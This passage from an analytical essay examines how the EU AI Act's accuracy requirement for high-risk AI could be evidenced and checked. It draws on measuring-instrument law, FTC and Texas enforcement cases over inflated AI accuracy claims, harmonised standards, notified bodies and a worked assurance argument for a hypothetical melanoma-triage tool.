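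These limits work because anyone with the right equipment can check a meter by running a known volume of water through it and reading the display. The skin tool either flags a melanoma or misses it, so its answers can't be slightly wrong, and a limit on the error of each answer would in effect ban misses. An accuracy requirement for such a tool has to apply to a rate over many patients, which again raises the questions of which patients and how many.

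Three other parts of the directive would transfer more easily. One requires the manufacturer to state the conditions in which the meter works, including the range of flow, temperature and pressure. For the skin tool, these would be the cameras, the lighting and the kinds of patient.

The directive also limits how much a meter's accuracy may decline with age. After a durability test based on the lifetime the manufacturer expects, a cold-water meter may be wrong by up to 2.5% at normal flow, and its reading may have changed by no more than 1.5%. But Article 15 doesn't define how much change still counts as consistent performance.

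Finally, a meter "shall not exploit" the permitted error or systematically favour one party. If a water company ordered meters that all read 1.9% too high, each would be within the limit, but a household that used 100 cubic metres a year would pay for almost two more. Article 15 has no such rule. If clinics complained about false alarms and the skin tool's maker responded by moving the cut-off, so that sensitivity fell from 92% to 90%, the maker's declaration would still be true.

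Numerical limits in law can also go out of date. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds error limits for the meters in electric-car chargers, which member states must apply from October 2028. According to its preamble, the technical requirements had not changed for more than 20 years, while instruments that the old rules didn't cover had come onto the market. That delay is tolerable for water meters but would be much too long for AI. Under the new rules, a charger's manufacturer chooses which of three accuracy classes to declare, with a permitted error of 2%, 1% or 0.5% at normal currents, and must then meet it. Regulators could likewise define a few levels of accuracy for a type of AI product, so that buyers could at least compare products.

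### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as over 98% accurate for all types of text. According to the FTC's false-advertising case *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company had no competent and reliable evidence for this claim. The model behind the tool was trained to classify academic writing, but customers used it mainly for marketing texts. It was right about 53% of the time on AI-generated text that wasn't academic.

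An FTC official said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss". That may be unfair, since 53% seems to be the share of AI-written texts that the tool recognised, and the FTC's analysis gives no rate of false alarms. If the tool had wrongly flagged only 2% of human texts, it would have been right 75.5% of the time on an even mix of the two, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Whether 53% was the detection rate or the overall accuracy, the advertised 98% was wrong for the texts that customers had.

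The figure could still have been correct for academic texts, in which case the company's mistake was to apply it to all other kinds of text.

Workado settled, so no court tested the FTC's figures. The FTC's final order allows Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims aren't misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence. The FTC's analysis of the proposed order adds that the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", but gives no sample size or confidence level. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the standard is still developing and will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

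### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a generative AI system that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 (a hallucination is a statement that the AI has made up). The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, and the company settled with him in September 2024. It must now either explain what any such figure in its advertising means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check its products.

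Pieces said that it had described its accuracy correctly and that the attorney general's press release "misrepresents" the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company also said that the industry lacks a common system for classifying hallucinations by risk.

That last point is fair, but it makes the claim harder to defend, because a rate of severe errors can't be interpreted until someone defines "severe", and a company can lower the rate by narrowing the definition. The rate would also be very hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours.

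### IntelliVision and Rite Aid

In December 2024 the FTC brought a similar case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The company claimed its software was free of racial and gender bias and among the most accurate on the market. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for either claim, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised. High average accuracy can't support a claim of no bias, because that claim covers every group.

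The FTC's case against Rite Aid concerned the pharmacy chain's use of facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it or kept track of false matches afterwards, and staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. If it uses other automated biometric systems for that purpose, it must test them before deployment and at least once a year afterwards, and stop using them if it can't control the risks.

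This case is the closest of the American ones to the AI Act's combination of a release gate and monitoring. It also shows that a regulator can hold the user of a system responsible for not checking its accuracy, even if another company made the system. But the order followed years of false accusations, and a fault could go undetected for months between yearly tests.

### Where the comparison with Article 15 ends

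The accepted evidence differed most clearly from the rejected evidence in how closely the claim matched the test. IDx tested a fixed version of its system with the kind of patients and operators it was intended for, and the FDA authorised it for that use. Workado's claim covered all texts, but its model was trained on only one type. The blood-test rules prevent this mismatch by prescribing the specimens, and the meter rules do so by requiring the manufacturer to state the operating conditions.

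It also mattered whether the company could have changed the result. In the IDx-DR trial, an outside firm held the data and independent experts graded the photographs. Pieces defined its error rate and calculated it itself. A company can do both honestly, but a regulator who sees only the final percentage cannot tell whether it did.

The FDA accepted a system that missed one case in eight, while Workado and Pieces got into trouble for claiming near-perfect accuracy. This suggests that a company doesn't need to exaggerate its accuracy to satisfy regulators, although these are only a few cases, and the American companies settled instead of arguing about the evidence in court.

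The advertising cases are a poor guide to how much accuracy Article 15 requires, because advertising law mainly punishes false or unsupported claims. Workado could have advertised a detection rate of 53% for marketing texts without misleading anyone. If the maker of a melanoma detection tool honestly measured and advertised a sensitivity of 60%, the FTC might have no reason to act, even if clinicians find 85% of melanomas. Under Article 15, the maker would also have to justify 60% as appropriate for the tool's purpose.

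The FDA's decision on IDx-DR is a better guide on that point, because the agency must weigh a device's benefits against its risks before allowing its sale. But the trial covered seven months of 2017 and one locked version of the software, so it couldn't show whether the system would still find 87% of cases after years of use, which Article 15 also covers.

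## What evidence would satisfy the AI Act, and who checks it?

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to compile technical documentation showing how the system meets each requirement for such systems, including accuracy. It doesn't require a trial like the one for IDx-DR. Under Article 11, the provider must complete the documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. An outside body examines the documentation before release for some systems, but for most, nobody outside the company has to read it unless an authority asks for it.

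### What goes into the file

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe its test data and metrics, explain why the metrics suit the system, and include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. It must state the accuracy it expects, both overall and for the specific groups of people it intends the system for. The documentation must also cover the main design choices and trade-offs, the changes the provider has made over the system's life, and the post-market monitoring plan.

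The amended Article 11(1), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets smaller companies supply all this in a simplified form. The file must still demonstrate compliance, so the skin tool's maker has to test its tool even if it uses the simplified form.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for developing and maintaining the product. It must include the tests the provider runs before, during and after development, and how often it runs them. Even a good result on a single release test would therefore not be enough. The skin tool's maker would need a schedule that covers tests during training, the gate for each version and the audits of unflagged lesions.

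Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 18 requires it to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Six months is too short for the skin tool. If a patient returned with a melanoma after a year, the company could show what accuracy it had promised, but perhaps not whether the tool had flagged that lesion or which version had assessed it. The company should keep each lesion's score, cut-off and version number for several years, as far as data protection law allows.

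A gate and a monitoring system produce much of the file, but people have to write the rest:

| Required | From the gate | From monitoring | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | The metrics in the release rule | The metrics the company tracks | Why they suit the purpose |
| Test reports | Version, test set, scores and date | Results of audits | The signature of a responsible person |
| Expected accuracy, overall and by group | An estimate for the test patients | An estimate for current patients | Which level the company promises, and why |
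| Changes to the system | The verdict on each version | The faults that led to a change | Which future changes the company plans |
| Monitoring plan | The baseline | Nothing until monitoring starts | Sample sizes, triggers and who must respond |

The most important gap in the evidence is the lack of reasons for the chosen accuracy level. A gate can show that version 2 of the skin tool finds 93% of melanomas, and an audit can roughly check this in the clinics, but neither explains why the company promises 90% and not 95%. Annex IV explicitly requires the provider to justify its choice of metrics, but not the level. The company should justify the level anyway, because Article 15 requires an appropriate one and the file has to demonstrate compliance with Article 15. One page might be enough to compare the tool with what it replaces, state how the company weighs a missed melanoma against a false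 alarm, and name who made that decision.

### Who examines the file before release

For most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, only the provider checks compliance before release. Under a procedure called internal control, it checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, confirms that its development and monitoring match the documentation, and signs a declaration of conformity.

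Biometric systems are an exception. Their providers can use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

The amended Article 43(3) makes the AI Act's requirements part of the skin tool's medical-device assessment, which a notified body carries out, and adds a review of the quality management system. The notified body can see the training and test data and ask for further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. It must also audit the quality management system periodically after release.

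These powers could catch an inaccurate tool, but the notified body is required to run its own tests only if it finds the company's tests unsatisfactory, and it may never see a problem in a neat file with a narrow confidence interval. The company also chooses the notified body and pays its fees. To remove suspicion, a company could ask the notified body to hold the test photographs and run the release gate on them.

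### Who can examine it afterwards

Once a system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can examine it whether or not a notified body has done so. Article 74 gives them full access to the provider's documentation and training, validation and test data. They can see the source code if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. Under the EU's general market surveillance law, they can also inspect premises without notice and obtain and test samples of a product.

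Such an authority could feasibly test the skin tool. If the company declares a sensitivity of 90% and the true figure is 85%, the authority would need photographs of about 250 melanomas for an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, with a 5% risk of wrongly failing a tool that meets its declaration. A national archive could supply that many, though a single clinic could not, and the authority could use the same photographs to test every competing product. It would have to keep them secret and add new ones regularly so that companies could not tailor their tools to the test.

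The amended Article 75 moves supervision of some systems to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office alone will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. National authorities will still supervise AI in regulated products, including the skin tool.

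The AI Office can order a company to give access to its system, explain it and preserve data, and can appoint independent experts. If a company doesn't cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company that breaches the accuracy requirement can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

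### What a standard can prove for the provider

If a company follows a harmonised standard, its AI system is presumed to conform, but only to the requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so authorities have to disprove conformity. They can still do so, for example with a test on 250 melanomas.

By December 2026 the presumption was available for quality management, through the standard EN 18286, but not for accuracy. Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard especially to Article 17. If the skin tool's maker follows the standard, an authority must presume that the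 company has proper test procedures, but need not presume that the tool finds 90% of melanomas or that 90% is enough.

iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the opening pages of the standard's October 2025 draft. The draft covers the company's whole way of working, with sections on validation, suppliers, changes to the system, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. Validation takes up about one of its roughly 55 pages, and monitoring about two. A medical-device company can add the requirements to its existing quality system instead of building another.

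The standards still in preparation in October covered accuracy, risk management, datasets, bias, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. Portail Qualité also lists a planned standard for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, prEN 18281, which could be the most useful one for the skin tool.

The gaps in the standards affect who has to examine a system. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These manufacturers therefore can't use the option until a standard or substitute covers accuracy.

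To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC can temporarily skip the final vote on a draft if its public enquiry has a positive outcome, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a hospital objected, for example, that the accuracy standard let companies choose misleading metrics, providers could benefit from the presumption of conformity for years before the committee answered the objection.

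The standards committee's secrecy has also drawn criticism. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), one complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to improve transparency. The complaint matters because these experts will help decide what evidence of accuracy an authority has to accept as a starting point.

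### Is a sound process enough?

An examiner can check how a company works much more easily than how well its product works. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no check of whether a provider has documented its system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A poor skin tool could pass every yes-or-no check, because deciding whether its thresholds suit the intended use and whether it performs reliably in real conditions requires judgement about the particular case.

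Those who favour checking the process argue that a general law can't do much more. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the Act follows the EU's product safety rules, which use technical standards to assess conformity. But the Act covers recruitment, exam marking and border control as well as medicine, which is one reason Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reject uniform thresholds. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents EN 18286 as a way to turn legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An inspector can also examine a process before the system has harmed anyone, whereas good evidence about results in the clinics may take years to gather.

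Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt think that this leaves too much to the provider. In *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024), they argue that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to settle hard ethical questions. If the bodies write only what everyone agrees on, developers will end up answering those questions, and the standards may create a false sense of safety. Laux and colleagues want standards to prescribe minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people affected locally can judge the results. A hospital could then decide whether a tool's miss rate is acceptable for its own patients. Schnurr's proposed minimum of average human accuracy would go further by limiting what the hospital could accept.

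Epic's first sepsis model shows how a well-documented process could support a misleading figure. Even if Epic had justified its use of billing codes and dated and signed every report, the model would still have missed most of the sepsis patients in Michigan, a problem that only an independent test revealed.

Inspections of a manufacturer's processes have already missed a dangerous product in the EU. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited it eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never had the implants tested. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the law at the time imposed no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although a notified body had to act on signs of a fault. Current EU medical-device law requires surprise audits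 at least every five years, and normally tests of sample devices as well.

Defenders of the process approach can reply that the implant maker committed fraud, which no standard prevents, and that silicone is easier to test by sample than software. A laboratory can analyse an implant quickly. All copies of the skin tool are identical, so a sample shows only that the clinics have the version in the file, and testing whether that version is accurate requires hundreds of diagnosed melanomas.

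Companies test on different patients and report different metrics, so a hospital comparing published results might choose the tool with the easiest test. Public test cases also leak into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. These are good reasons to prescribe how companies report their results and to keep the test photographs secret, but not to keep the results secret. The Act already requires providers of most Annex III systems to put their instructions for use, which include the declared accuracy, into a public EU database, but they don't have to publish the test reports behind the figures.

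*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible checks into controls, which examine how an organisation works, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. It treats the two as complementary. But its mapping lists only one check under accuracy, a review of whether the system's confidence scores match its performance. A skin tool that gave every lesion a score of 2% would pass that check, since 2% of lesions are melanomas, but with a cut-off of 5% it would never flag a melanoma. The paper doesn't present its mapping as complete, and an examiner should add the central measurements it omits, sensitivity and specificity.

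How much evidence to demand should depend on whether an outsider can find out the right answers. For the skin tool, a laboratory can establish most diagnoses, so the examiner should not rely on the company's process alone. The company should have an outside body test each major version on photographs the company has never seen, and publish the result. For a recruitment tool, nobody learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. An outside tester could check whether the tool treats similar applications alike, but not how often it rejects the best candidate, so the examiner has to rely more on the provider's reasons and procedures. Unfortunately, no outsider has to examine recruitment tools before release.

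### An assurance argument for the skin tool

The company could use an assurance argument to connect the items in its file. In it, the company would link a claim to its evidence and state what has to be true for the evidence to support the claim. Engineers use such arguments for railways and nuclear plants. The AI Act doesn't require one, but with one, an examiner would know where to look for mistakes.

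Suppose version 2 has been in use for a year. Before release, it found 1,209 of 1,300 melanomas in the test set (93%) and left 7,938 of 9,800 harmless lesions unflagged (81%). The one-sided 95% lower bounds are 91.7% and 80.3%, so both are above the declared minimums. Since then, the tool has flagged 967 melanomas in the clinics, and dermatologists have examined a random tenth of the unflagged lesions, about 4,100, and found seven more. The company's overall claim is that the tool is accurate enough to decide which patients a dermatologist sees first. It depends on four narrower claims:

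| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 met the declared levels in the test | 93% and 81%, with lower bounds above 90% and 80% | The diagnoses are right, and no test photograph was in the training data | Leaked photographs, wrong diagnoses or a cut-off that changed after the test |
| It meets the declared sensitivity in the clinics (**weakest link**) | Seven misses in the audit, for an estimate of 93% | Dermatologists recognise the melanomas that the tool missed | Later diagnoses that reveal many more misses |
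| The company would notice a large fall after an update | Dermatologists examine every unflagged lesion for six weeks after each update | Clinics report the diagnoses promptly and completely | Clinics that skip examinations or lose results |
| The levels are appropriate | The flagged group contains 18.6 of 20 melanomas a week, against about four among as many patients seen in order of arrival | A dermatologist sees everyone within two weeks | A clinic that sends unflagged patients home, or a queue of six months |

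The claim about sensitivity in the clinics has the weakest support because it rests on seven cases. The 95% interval runs from about 87% to 97%, so the audit would not prove the declared 90% even if the dermatologists recognised every melanoma in it. They may have missed some. If they recognised only 60%, the same seven cases would represent about 117 missed melanomas a year instead of 70, and the estimated sensitivity would be 89%, below the declared minimum.

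The company needs a way to find melanomas that both the tool and the dermatologists missed, and adding photographs to the release test wouldn't provide one. It could have the clinics examine the audited patients again after a few months. Where the law allows, it could also compare its records with a cancer registry, which collects diagnoses from all hospitals in a region, to find patients who were diagnosed elsewhere. Some of the melanomas in the registry will have developed after the photograph, so a specialist would have to review the original image before a melanoma is counted as a miss. The company should write these checks into the monitoring plan before release, along with the number of additional misses that would make it withdraw the claim.
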